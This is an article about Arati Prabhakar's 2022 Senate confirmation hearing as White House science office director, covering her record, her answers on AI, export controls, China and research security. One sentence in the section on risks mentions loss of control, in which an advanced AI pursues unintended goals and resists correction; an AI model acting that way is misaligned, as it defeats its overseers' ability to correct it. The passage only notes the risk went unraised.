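# Arati Prabhakar's 2022 Senate confirmation hearing as director of the White House science office

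## The vacancy at the White House science office and the nominee's record

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from October 2022 to January 2025. The position required Senate confirmation, and on the morning of 20 July 2022 the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation questioned her for about an hour and a half. Artificial intelligence (AI) came up only in passing. She discussed it mostly in written answers to senators, which appeared with the transcript two years later in the committee's official record, *Nomination of Dr. Arati Prabhakar, to Be the Director* (2024).

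### The office and its new rank

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate federal agencies' work in those fields. It also helps the president's budget office draw up the federal research budget. It runs no laboratories, and in early 2022 it had roughly 140 staff. Prabhakar told the committee that the founding law gave OSTP a modest budget so that it would borrow people and resources from agencies and from outside government. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, noted in a written question that she would not formally be in charge of the agencies that award research grants, but that what she chose to emphasise would affect them.

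Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who introduced Prabhakar, said that the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the Commerce Department and OSTP each had a separate list of the technologies that mattered most in competition with China. He thought OSTP, "when properly led", was perhaps the only place that could look across all of them.

President Biden had raised the director's post to Cabinet level at the start of his term, for the first time in the office's history. The rank brought no new legal powers, but it gave the director a seat beside the heads of departments that had them. Asked about cybersecurity, Prabhakar said that research was half of the problem and that the other half was getting organisations to act on what they already knew, for instance by installing a patch. She hoped to use the Cabinet seat to connect science to the parts of government where that happens.

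The office was also about to get much more work. The night before the hearing, the Senate voted to advance the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August. Several senators still called it USICA, after an earlier version, the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act. The bill combined money for American semiconductor manufacturing with a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, regional technology hubs, and support for ten key technology areas, including AI and quantum science. It also assigned OSTP's director to write a national science and technology strategy for Congress. *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director* (Thomas, 2022) reports that the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, credited Prabhakar with helping to shape the technology directorate before her nomination.

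### How a confirmation works

The president sends a nomination to the Senate, which refers it to a committee. The nominee fills in a long questionnaire on career, publications and possible conflicts of interest, then answers questions in public. Senators may follow up in writing. The committee votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate, where a simple majority decides.

Senators had until 25 July to submit written questions, and Prabhakar had until 1 August to reply. *Senate Committee Favorably Reports Out Prabhakar as OSTP Director* (Kuo, 2022) dates the committee's approval to 27 July. She must have replied quickly, because by then the committee's senior Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, was already objecting to some of her written answers. The full Senate confirmed her on 22 September by 56 votes to 40.

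Prabhakar's written answers are good evidence of what the administration was willing to have a nominee commit to, but weaker evidence of what she had worked out for herself. Nominees usually prepare written answers with the administration's help, so these tend to follow existing policy more closely than spoken testimony does. Prabhakar gave Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, nearly the same paragraph on why Congress should pass the CHIPS bill. Her replies to two senators who asked about the workplace at OSTP also match almost sentence for sentence.

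### Why the post was empty

Her predecessor, the geneticist Eric Lander, had lasted eight months. Rachel Wallace, an OSTP lawyer whom he had demoted from general counsel, filed a complaint about his conduct, and the White House opened an investigation in the autumn of 2021. By December officials had found the bullying allegations credible and concluded that Lander had broken the White House's workplace policy, according to Thomas's *Science Advisor Eric Lander Resigns in Disgrace* (2022). The White House imposed mild remedies, requiring OSTP's staff to take training on the policy and Lander to hold more meetings with subordinates, and planned to review his behaviour again after 30 to 45 days. Biden had promised at the start of his presidency to fire "on the spot" any appointee he heard treating a colleague with disrespect.

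A staff member then leaked a recording of a briefing on the investigation to Politico. Politico published its story on 7 February 2022, and Lander submitted his resignation within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Top White House science adviser announces resignation after reports of bullying* (2022).

The sources disagree about some details. In a written question to Prabhakar, Cantwell said that the White House investigation had revealed complaints from fourteen OSTP employees. In Thomas's account, the fourteen were current and former staff who described Lander's behaviour to Politico's reporter after the investigation had ended. Thomas's account is probably right, because it is much more specific and dates from the day after the resignation. Wicker gave another chronology, in which the White House counsel's office closed the matter in October 2021 and officials admitted the breach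 of policy only on 28 January 2022. These differences don't change the finding against Lander, but they do affect how long the White House knew and did little, which was what angered the committee.

Biden split the job between two people until the Senate confirmed a permanent successor. On 16 February he gave the duties of OSTP director to Alondra Nelson and those of presidential science adviser to Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, according to the White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022). Nelson, a sociologist, was already OSTP's deputy director for science and society, and she and Lander had announced the office's AI Bill of Rights project in October 2021. The person most closely associated with OSTP's AI work was therefore running the office while the Senate considered Prabhakar's nomination.

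On 1 April the committee's leaders from both parties wrote to Biden asking for a nominee, but got no reply. Wicker wrote again in May. In that letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Calls on Biden Administration to Fill Leadership Gap at OSTP* (2022), he said that his staff were still receiving reports of a toxic workplace and that some senior managers from Lander's time were still there. Biden nominated Prabhakar on 21 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Approves Dr. Prabhakar for OSTP Director* (2022), though her own questionnaire gives the date as 22 June.

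Wicker told Prabhakar at the hearing that her first job would be making sure that everyone at OSTP was treated fairly. "People will be my first priority," she said, and she credited Nelson with having laid the foundation for a respectful office. Cantwell asked in writing how she would restore trust, and mentioned reports that staff who raised concerns had faced retaliation. Prabhakar promised to listen to employees about the office's history and current state, and to set expectations for mutual respect and meet them herself. She did not explain how staff could safely complain about a director, which the arrangements under Lander had failed to ensure. She had agreed to protect whistleblowers and congressional witnesses from reprisal, but only in a one-word answer on the committee's standard questionnaire for nominees.

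### From semiconductors to DARPA

Prabhakar's family moved from New Delhi to the United States when she was three. She studied electrical engineering at Texas Tech University and in 1984 became the first woman to earn a doctorate in applied physics from the California Institute of Technology, with a thesis on defects in semiconductor materials. After two years at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, she joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, where she managed programmes and became the first director of its microelectronics office. In 1993, aged 34, she took over the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which then had about 3,200 employees. She left in 1997 for Silicon Valley, where she worked for two technology companies and then spent a decade as a venture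 capitalist. She returned to DARPA as its director from July 2012 to January 2017. Before her nomination she was running Actuate, a nonprofit she had co-founded to try new ways of organising research on problems such as climate and health.

Prabhakar was a semiconductor engineer who became a manager of other people's research. She was not an AI researcher, and nobody at the hearing presented her as one. Cantwell listed three DARPA achievements under her: a system for detecting nuclear material, tools for finding human trafficking networks on the hidden parts of the web, and a biotechnology office whose early work contributed to mRNA vaccines. Her supporters included Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had overseen DARPA from the House Armed Services Committee. He praised her willingness to let study results decide what came next.

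Still, DARPA spent heavily on AI in those years. The agency has no laboratories of its own. Its managers set a hard problem, have outside teams work on it, and measure the results, sometimes in public.

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, teams built robots for disaster sites too dangerous for people. At the finals in California in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour for their robot to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA degraded the radio link so that human operators could not steer every movement. Three teams finished all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 45 minutes. Many of the other robots fell over.

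In the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems played a hacking contest against one another without human operators. Each system had to find flaws in programs it had never seen and repair its own copies without breaking them, and it scored by demonstrating flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, and Prabhakar took part in the award ceremony. Mayhem then entered the human tournament at the DEF CON hacker convention the same week and came last.

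DARPA started Explainable AI because the machine-learning systems that performed best could not give users a usable reason for their decisions, a serious drawback for soldiers and intelligence analysts. It invited proposals in August 2016. The research teams started work in 2017, after Prabhakar had left, so she oversaw the launch but not the results. The teams built systems that gave some explanation of their decisions, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that had mattered, and tested whether this helped volunteers predict the system's behaviour and do the task better. The programme's managers reported in 2021 that people preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Reading the explanations also took effort, which could slow people down.

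### What she had said about AI

Most of Prabhakar's public remarks on AI as DARPA director were part of the debate over the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology to stay ahead of Russia and China. It was called the third because the United States had made two earlier efforts to offset Soviet strength, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons in the 1970s. At a 2016 event with Prabhakar, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the strategy combined technologies such as automation and AI with new ways of operating, according to DEFTECH's *Advanced Tech, New Operational Constructs Underlie Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

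Prabhakar said that February, in an account for Breaking Defense's *Faster Than Thought* (2016), that DARPA's contribution to the Third Offset Strategy was AI that helps people make sense of floods of data and decide better, even in battle. Defence officials called this the centaur model, half human and half machine. She said that components of the strategy were already visible in many of DARPA's programmes. By July the trade press was putting more emphasis on autonomy. *DoD, DARPA Eye Autonomous AI Tech in Support of Third Offset Strategy* (Nicholas, 2016) described AI that would operate robots and act in cyberspace autonomously. DARPA was funding both kinds of AI. The Cyber Grand Challenge had no human in the loop, while Explainable AI was useful only if a human was there to read the explanation.

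In January 2017, her last month at the agency, Prabhakar published *The merging of humans and machines is happening now* in Wired. The article opens at Harvard Medical School, where two researchers, Peter Sorger and Ben Gyori, are "brainstorming with a computer" about why a powerful melanoma drug stops working after a few months. She again saw promise in people and machines reasoning together. The experiment was still running, but she wrote that if the approach succeeded, it might change how people make discoveries in countless other fields.

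She had also shown some unease about where such technologies might lead. In a 2014 CBS News interview that she listed for the committee, she called advances in neuroscience "exciting and terrifying", and in November 2017 she spoke at a Stanford symposium on AI, automation and society. At the hearing she said that after leaving DARPA she had kept asking herself how innovators might deal with "the dark side of the information revolution". By then, AI was one of several concerns. Her 2020 essay *In the Realm of the Barely Feasible*, in Issues in Science and Technology, came up in the proceedings only because Cruz quoted a sentence from it about greenhouse gases.

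Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, was the only senator who pressed Prabhakar on the Third Offset strategy. Fischer had chaired the Senate subcommittee to which Prabhakar (2016) described DARPA's part in the strategy, and she remembered that it had been hard "to get some straight answers" about its goals. When Fischer asked what she had learned, Prabhakar said that she had been out of national security for five years and expected to feel like Rip Van Winkle on her return. She said that at DARPA she had thought the military needed to "get on an escalator" and keep improving, rather than simply move to a new fixed set of weapons, because everyone now had access to the same leading-edge components. This argument about speed applies to AI at least as well as to the hypersonic weapons she mentioned, but she did not make that connection and Fischer did not ask her to.

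John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how her time at DARPA and NIST had shaped her idea of OSTP. She said the favourite word was "risk" at DARPA and "careful" at NIST. She thought each word suited its agency, since DARPA exists to produce breakthroughs for national security and NIST maintains the measurements and standards that everyone else relies on. As OSTP director, she wanted to let each agency be good at its own mission and to remove the barriers that kept agencies from working together. She used the same two words in a written answer to Fischer, again without choosing between them for OSTP. She added that having an effect at both agencies had taken much more than the science: weighing ethical considerations, listening to sceptics as well as enthusiasts, and persuading people to adopt what worked.

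## What she told senators about artificial intelligence

Prabhakar said very little about AI at the hearing, and senators hardly asked about it. Her prepared statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, does not mention it. When the committee asked in its questionnaire for the top three challenges facing OSTP, she wrote about strengthening federal research, about problems such as pandemics, climate change and military competition, and about the office's own staff. Cantwell mentioned AI in her opening remarks only in a list with quantum science, cybersecurity and biotechnology. TechTarget's *Biden's nominee for OSTP director brings experience to role*, a news report of the hearing, mentions AI only in a background sentence about the AI Bill of Rights that Lander and his staff had started.

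The hearing took place in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, an earlier program that writes text, in 2020, and some specialists in Washington were paying close attention, but most senators on the committee were not. In February 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee considered Michael Kratsios, President Trump's nominee for the same post. Its *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025) opened with a question from John Thune of South Dakota about how to regulate AI. Thune had also sat on the committee in 2022 but had asked Prabhakar no questions.

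### What she said aloud

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was the only senator who asked her directly about AI at the hearing. He and Thune had worked on the AV START Act, a bill to set federal rules for testing and deploying self-driving vehicles, which never became law. Peters argued that building such vehicles in the United States would help turn AI research into products and bring more money into the field. He then asked her to commit both to promoting the safe testing and deployment of self-driving vehicles and to supporting AI research for industry generally.

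Prabhakar answered "yes, absolutely" and then talked only about vehicles. Researchers find them exciting and companies see a market, she said, but the fundamental question is safety. Many people work on self-driving because they hope it will reduce traffic deaths. She found that prospect "very tantalizing" but would not count on it. Autonomous vehicles raise different safety problems from human drivers, she said, and until someone understands those problems and proves the vehicles safe, "then we don't have it".

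This was her most substantial statement about AI that morning, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system. She didn't say what would count as proof, which is the hard part. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles before its fatality rate could show that it was safer. Regulators who don't want to wait that long have to accept weaker evidence, such as simulations or counts of minor crashes. Prabhakar probably knew this debate well, since her questionnaire shows that she sat on Ford's technical advisory council from 2018 to 2020, when the company was investing in self-driving cars.

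When Fischer asked how she would use her scientific training in a policy job, Prabhakar listed four problems: unequal opportunity, climate change, health and "the dark side of the information revolution". She did not explain the last one, but she probably had privacy and trust in mind more than AI. Her prepared statement lists the erosion of both among the great challenges Biden had named, and she told Warnock in writing that the country needed to restore trust in "the Information Age".

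Cybersecurity took up more of the hearing. Cantwell said that probably every committee in Congress had held a hearing on it, and asked how OSTP could coordinate the government's response. Prabhakar said that for decades the problem had seemed to get worse faster than anyone could keep up. She said research could make defences better and more automated, but organisations often left known fixes unused because they lacked "sufficient incentives" or were not worried enough. She did not say which incentives she would change, or whether she would use legal liability, insurance or the terms of federal contracts to do so. Cantwell suggested a regular national review like the one that Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, had produced for energy. Prabhakar agreed that such reports can have a large effect, but said someone still has to persuade people to act on them.

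She did not mention AI on this subject either, despite having overseen DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Her own diagnosis suggests a limit to automated defence, because even if a machine can write a patch in minutes, an organisation that ignores patches written by people can ignore that one too.

### The AI Bill of Rights, neutrality and testing

Eleven senators sent written questions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2022) contains 23 main questions from Republicans, four of them chiefly about AI or autonomous systems. Among the Democrats in the committee's *Questions for the Record from Chair Cantwell to Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2022), only Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut asked specifically about AI. Kyrsten Sinema and Ben Ray Luján mentioned it in questions about the CHIPS bill and the research budget, but Prabhakar did not address it in her replies to them.

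Blumenthal asked Prabhakar whether she supported OSTP's work on an AI Bill of Rights and would continue it. She said yes to both, adding that society had to make sure it used AI in ways that reflect American values, and that AI systems must protect civil rights in both their design and their use. The commitment was easy to make, since OSTP had been working on the project for nine months and published the result that October. Blumenthal did not ask whether the rights would bind anyone, and Prabhakar did not offer a view. That was the main question for a bill of rights, because people depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the system if no court or agency enforces their rights.

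Wicker asked whether OSTP would be "technology-neutral" towards the quantum and AI industries, meaning that it would set goals without favouring one technical way of reaching them. He was thinking mainly of quantum computing, where companies were building machines on several rival designs and Congress did not want officials to choose one too early. Prabhakar promised that OSTP's efforts would "embrace a wide variety of technical approaches and actors".

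It is harder to tell what this promise meant for AI. By 2022 most leading developers had settled on the same approach, training ever larger neural networks, and few organisations had the money to compete. Openness to a variety of "actors" would have meant helping those that could not afford to, and Prabhakar did not tell Wicker how OSTP would do so.

Senator Fischer considered testing critical to public trust in AI and autonomous systems. She asked whether Prabhakar saw gaps in the country's testing facilities and how OSTP would fill them. Prabhakar agreed that testing mattered and pointed to the National AI Research Resource, then only a proposal, as one possible way to fill any gaps.

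The National AI Research Resource was meant to give university researchers and students the computing power, data and software tools that large technology companies already had. Under a law enacted in January 2021, a task force led jointly by OSTP and the National Science Foundation was studying whether to build it and how. In an interim report in May 2022, the task force proposed linking computers, data collections and test facilities through a single entry point so that researchers could apply for time on them. In its final report in January 2023, the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

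Her answer to Fischer was incomplete. Shared computers would help academics examine AI systems, and Prabhakar limited her claim to testing "in the context of research". But an autonomous vehicle or weapon also needs a physical test range, agreed measures of reliability, and a rule about who has to pass the test before using it. She didn't identify gaps in any of these, or mention NIST, her former agency, which specializes in measurement and was then drafting a framework for managing AI risks. She volunteered that she would support an AI Bill of Rights.

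Fischer also complained that "services" (presumably the armed services) were each developing autonomy separately, and asked how OSTP could break down the barriers between agencies and private companies. Prabhakar replied that OSTP housed the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI work across the government, and that she looked forward to supporting it. She did not say how a small White House office would get the Army, Navy and Air Force to share programmes that each funds from its own budget. Nor did she draw on her four and a half years at the Pentagon, where she had seen that problem firsthand.

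### Cruz's question about controls

Cruz, who had chaired a Senate hearing on AI in 2016, asked the most searching questions. He asked what she saw as AI's greatest promises and challenges. He then quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel Congress had created, which in 2021 called AI the "quintessential 'dual use' technology", meaning it has both civilian and military purposes.

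Governments already restrict other dual-use technologies. An American company needs a licence to export many rocket components and the know-how behind them, and officials can refuse if they think the buyer is building missiles. Cruz noted that such rules had even covered games consoles because of their computing power. (Japan restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 in 2000 for that reason.) He asked whether something similar was possible for AI and what it would look like.

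Prabhakar addressed all of this in four sentences. She said AI was already producing economic growth and transforming military power, for both the United States and its competitors. Its use posed risks to Americans' privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so she considered responsible development vital. She said AI depended on algorithms, data and computing power, and that governments could protect each in various ways. She said she would promote responsible AI and protect America's advantage "by exploring all policy responses".

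Prabhakar told Cruz that controls were possible but proposed no design for them. Cruz had asked about stopping the spread of a dangerous technology, while she wrote about protecting an American lead. These aims can conflict. A government that only wants to stay ahead may let its companies sell anything to friendly countries, but one that worries about spread has to ask whether some systems are too dangerous to sell to anyone.

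Computer scientists had long divided AI into the same three parts as Prabhakar did. Ben Buchanan used the division in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He summed up machine learning as computing power running algorithms that learn from data, and used GPT-3 as his example. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word, then trained it for days on powerful computers. By 2022 Buchanan was working in the White House. The division was too common to show who drafted Prabhakar's answer, but it was how the administration's own AI specialists thought about the subject.

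Controls on data could include export licences for sensitive data sets, tighter security for government records, or limits on sales of Americans' personal information to foreign companies. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) thought export controls made sense for militarily sensitive data and that existing rules already covered it. He expected controls on other data sets to fail because anyone can gather text and pictures from the open web, and a rival state can collect data on its own population. Buchanan had argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that China was already strong in data and algorithms.

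Algorithms are even harder to contain. Researchers publish the basic methods, many of them decades old, and American companies give away the software libraries that people use to build AI systems. Flynn compared such a library to a machine shop where anyone can make specialised tools. The companies don't want to stop people copying the libraries, because outside programmers improve the software for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. Flynn argued that an export ban would mostly hurt American researchers, while everyone else carried on. He was more hopeful about controlling finished software for a particular purpose, such as surveillance, because the companies that sell it also want to prevent copying.

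A trained model does not fit neatly into Prabhakar's list. Training produces a file of numbers, and anyone who steals or downloads it gets much of the benefit of the data, algorithms and computing used to make it. They still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. Flynn treated trained models as a kind of algorithm, but protecting one mostly means guarding a file, and export licences do little to prevent theft.

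Chips are easier to control than programs because they are physical objects, which laboratories cannot share by copying. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four practical advantages for governments: they can detect chips, keep them from particular buyers, measure how much computing they provide, and concentrate on the few bottlenecks in the supply chain.

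Flynn wanted export controls to begin with the machines that make chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94% of the market for these machines. The photolithography machines he singled out, which print circuits onto silicon, came from a single firm that made a few dozen a year at $116 million each. He thought broad controls on chips alone would backfire. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, its builders used a Chinese design instead, and it was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years.

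NSCAI, the commission Cruz was quoting, had reached much the same conclusion as Prabhakar. In *Technology Protection*, a chapter of its 2021 report, it warned that AI's dual use made workable controls extremely difficult to design. It recommended targeting chip-making equipment and persuading the Netherlands and Japan to refuse licences for sales to China.

Prabhakar may have had a good reason to be vague. Buchanan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and a few White House colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 putting export controls on chips in place. The government announced the controls on 7 October 2022, in her first week in office. As a nominee she may not have known about the plan, and if she did, she could hardly have revealed it to Cruz.

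Even so, chips proved harder to control than the comparison with rockets suggests. Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, which American officials judged nearly as good for training AI. The government tightened the rules a year later, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Lennart Heim also pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that a company can use AI chips remotely, in a data centre abroad, which nobody can do with a missile. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists a Remote Access Security Act among recent bills to close gaps in the controls.

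### The risks she named and the ones she left out

Prabhakar named AI's dangers to "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties," using that phrase with both Cruz and Fischer. It covers harms that people were already suffering in 2022, such as when a biased program helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or when the police rely on a faulty face-recognition match. She also named the military strength that AI might give to competitors as a danger.

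She did not mention that someone might use AI to design a weapon or attack a computer network, or that it might put people out of work. She also did not mention loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists their attempts to correct it. No senator asked her about any of these risks, and her answer was only 85 words long, so it would be unfair to treat the omissions as a considered judgement.

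Cruz also asked about gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a virus more dangerous to study it. She wrote that this research can be dangerous but can also be critically important with the right guardrails, and that it "must be deeply thought through". She had applied a similar standard to self-driving cars when she told Peters that safety had to be proved. She called for responsible development of AI in general, but the risks she described to Cruz came from how people use it, and she proposed no check that a developer would have to pass before training a more powerful system.

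## China, research security and the disputes before the vote

China came up more often than AI, both at the hearing and in the written questions. Warner raised it before Prabhakar had spoken. He said that China had announced which technologies it wanted to dominate, and complained that the United States had four separate lists. FedScoop, which covers government technology, opened its report on the hearing with senators urging Prabhakar to reconcile agencies' priorities.

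She would have had trouble doing so. Agencies make these lists for different jobs, such as choosing research to fund or deciding which foreign investments to examine, so some differences between the lists are sensible. Congress was also about to add its own list of ten technology areas in the CHIPS bill, whose semiconductor provisions Warner had helped write. OSTP published a revised list of 18 areas under Prabhakar in February 2024, when the Pentagon still had a separate list of 14.

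Warner also said the United States had been "a little bit asleep at the switch" in the international bodies that set technical standards. He said China had a leading telecoms company in Huawei and was also setting the rules and protocols that other companies' equipment had to follow. Although Prabhakar had run the federal standards agency, she did not respond to this point. She returned instead to his remark that America's quarrel was with the Communist Party and Xi Jinping, not with Chinese people or the diaspora.

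### What to keep open and what to protect

Wicker asked about research security during the hearing, as one of three subjects he hoped to cover in four and a half minutes. He said FBI Director Christopher Wray considered it a real problem. Prabhakar agreed and said competition with China had created issues the government had to deal with.

Her starting point was that the most fundamental research should be "open and widely available to the research community". This stops being true as work moves into applied research and then into products. For example, a physicist who discovers how a new material conducts electricity would publish the result, while a company that learns to make chips from the material would keep its process secret. Publication lets other scientists find mistakes and build on the work, and the country that funded it also benefits from their corrections.

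American policy had rested on a similar idea since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it needed to control. His directive counted applied research as fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish it, while Prabhakar seemed willing to start protecting work somewhat earlier. She did not say where protection should begin or who should decide, which is what universities most need to know. Deciding where to begin is especially hard in AI, one of the fields that Wicker said China was trying to dominate, because a company can publish a new method and sell a product based on it within months.

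On enforcement, Prabhakar said the government was concerned about espionage and other countries taking undue advantage of American research, and that it should not "inappropriately go after individuals" who were working honestly.

She didn't give an example, but everyone in the room would have known of some. In 2018 the Justice Department had started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to China. Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month, five months before the hearing, after critics argued that it had treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

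### NSPM-33 and the written answers

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, or NSPM-33, on 14 January 2021, six days before he left office. It relies mainly on disclosure by scientists who apply for federal grants. They must list their other appointments and sources of research money, including foreign ones, so that the funding agency can see whether another government is paying for the same work or has a claim on the results.

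Most university researchers could legally accept Chinese money, but lying to the government about it was a crime. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, of making false statements about his part in the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits scientists working abroad. His case supports Prabhakar's point about foreign-born researchers, because investigators who looked only at that group would have missed him.

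NSPM-33 left much of the detail to the agencies that award grants. In January 2022, OSTP issued guidance to keep those agencies from each writing different rules. The guidance called for common disclosure forms and digital identifiers that stay with researchers when they change jobs. Agencies were to share information about violations and set penalties, which could range from rejecting an application to ending a grant. Universities and other institutions that received more than $50 million a year in federal research money would also need a security programme covering computer systems, foreign travel, staff training and export controls.

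Wicker asked in writing about the status of this work. Prabhakar replied that OSTP had issued guidance in January and was still coordinating the work. Wicker had already mentioned the January guidance in his question, so she told him almost nothing new, though as an outsider she may not have known much more.

He also asked what the government could do with universities and industry to stop espionage. He wrote that Chinese theft of intellectual property cost the United States as much as $600 billion a year. That figure is the top of a range published by a private commission in 2017, and it includes counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets. Prabhakar promised "several steps" but named only one, the standard disclosure rules under NSPM-33. Those rules can expose a professor with a second, secret laboratory in China, but they do nothing about a hacker who steals a manufacturer's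 designs and very little about pirated software.

Cruz asked how she would balance security with collaboration, given "what seems to be a renewed embrace of China". Her written reply repeated much of the one she had sent Wicker, including a promise to respect researchers from other countries. She added that some governments, including China's, "engage in espionage and theft", but did not respond to the charge that Biden was embracing China.

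In the same set of questions, Cruz said that civilian and military research were nearly impossible to separate in China but rarely mixed in the West, and he asked how Prabhakar would preserve that separation. She answered that she would promote technology for "a diverse set of civilian and military missions", which avoided the question and implicitly departed from his premise. DARPA, which she had led, pays civilian universities to do military research, and its early computer network grew into the internet. A better contrast is that American researchers can usually refuse military work. In 2018, Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and a Chinese company would find that much harder. Prabhakar would have given a stronger answer if she had explained this to Cruz.

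She was clearer about minerals. When asked whether the United States should bring home the supply chain for critical minerals, including the rare earths that China dominates, she wrote "Yes" and added that the country should also help its allies produce and process more of these minerals.

### Spending more and moving faster

Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had spent years on the CHIPS bill, asked her to discuss why Congress should invest in research to win "the technological arms race against China". She agreed with him, writing that the United States could no longer take its leadership for granted and that its safety and prosperity depended on that leadership.

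Mike Lee, a sceptical Utah Republican, asked whether the plan was simply to outspend China, and whether changes to regulation and taxes would do more. He also asked which programmes the federal government should eliminate and how much it should spend on research, suggesting $100 billion or $250 billion as possible answers.

Prabhakar agreed that the country should use every tool it had. She argued that the bill would do more than add money to existing programmes, because it would bring core semiconductor production to the United States and try new ways of spreading innovation between regions. She wrote that the United States needed these measures to keep its lead because China's research budget was growing rapidly and had a strategic focus. She gave Lee no figure for total spending and named no programme to cut. She said that in her experience research agencies already faced "very substantial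 scrutiny" from their superiors and Congress. That fairly describes DARPA and NIST, but Lee had asked about waste across the government, and close supervision of an agency does not prove that each of its programmes is worth the money.

He also asked what government should leave to companies. She considered federal support essential for basic and applied research, which whole industries can build on, and for products the government itself needs, such as weapons and weather satellites. She wrote that companies spent substantially more than the government, but almost all of it on their own products. This division fits her view of security fairly well, since most of the product development she wanted to protect takes place inside companies that already have reasons to guard it.

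Her exchange with Fischer about the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy best shows how she thought about China as a military rival. She compared the mid-2010s to the years after Vietnam, when the Pentagon came out of a long ground war and found that the Soviet Union had made great strides. After Iraq and Afghanistan, she said, it found "an incredibly powerful China" and advanced technology on sale around the world. In that context, she called for a military that kept improving.

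This argument is in some tension with the case for research security. If rivals can already buy the leading components, secrecy gains the United States some time at best, and the advantage goes to whoever improves fastest. Open research and foreign talent both speed up improvement. Prabhakar did not draw this connection, but it suggests that her caution about restricting basic research had a basis beyond courtesy to universities.

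### Schmidt, settled science and natural gas

*What's Ahead*, a weekly newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, judged her reception mostly positive. The unfriendly moments had little to do with AI or China.

Wicker was polite but pointed about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the AI commission that Cruz quoted in his written questions. Politico had reported in March that Schmidt's philanthropy was indirectly paying some of OSTP's staff and consultants. Wicker found "something unseemly" in that, and said that Prabhakar herself had business ties with Schmidt. He was probably referring to money that Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, had given to her nonprofit, Actuate. Thomas reported that Lander had clashed with OSTP's lawyers over ethics questions, including the use of staff paid this way, and that OSTP and Schmidt both defended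 the arrangement.

Prabhakar said that even the appearance of a conflict of interest does damage because people outside government stop believing their ideas will get a fair hearing. But she defended OSTP's practice of borrowing staff. She mentioned neither Schmidt nor her own nonprofit. In her questionnaire, she said only that an ethics agreement with OSTP would resolve any conflicts. A consultant paid by a technology billionaire raises quite different concerns from a borrowed university professor, and Wicker did not get an answer about those concerns.

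Cruz began by asking whether "settled science" existed. Prabhakar said a consensus can survive so much testing that it starts to feel immutable, but "it never really fully is." Cruz agreed. He then quoted Rachel Levine, the assistant secretary for health, who had said there was no debate among doctors about the validity of gender-affirming care, and asked whether it was acceptable to question the effects of giving powerful drugs to children. Prabhakar called the subject complex, said respect for the people involved was fundamental, and admitted she did not know the field well. Cruz told her she was putting politics before science.

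Prabhakar's first answer implied a yes, and she could have said yes without taking a position on the treatment. But Levine had made a claim about medical opinion, and Cruz turned it into a ban on asking questions. Later in the hearing, Hickenlooper made the argument more usefully. He said that science may never be completely settled, but people eventually have to decide using what they know and be willing to change course.

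In a written follow-up, Cruz said he feared that agencies funded only research that supported the prevailing view of climate change, and asked how Prabhakar would get money to both sides of a scientific debate. She said she would support OSTP's work on scientific integrity. That work mostly concerns political interference with government scientists, so it would do little about Cruz's complaint over who wins grants.

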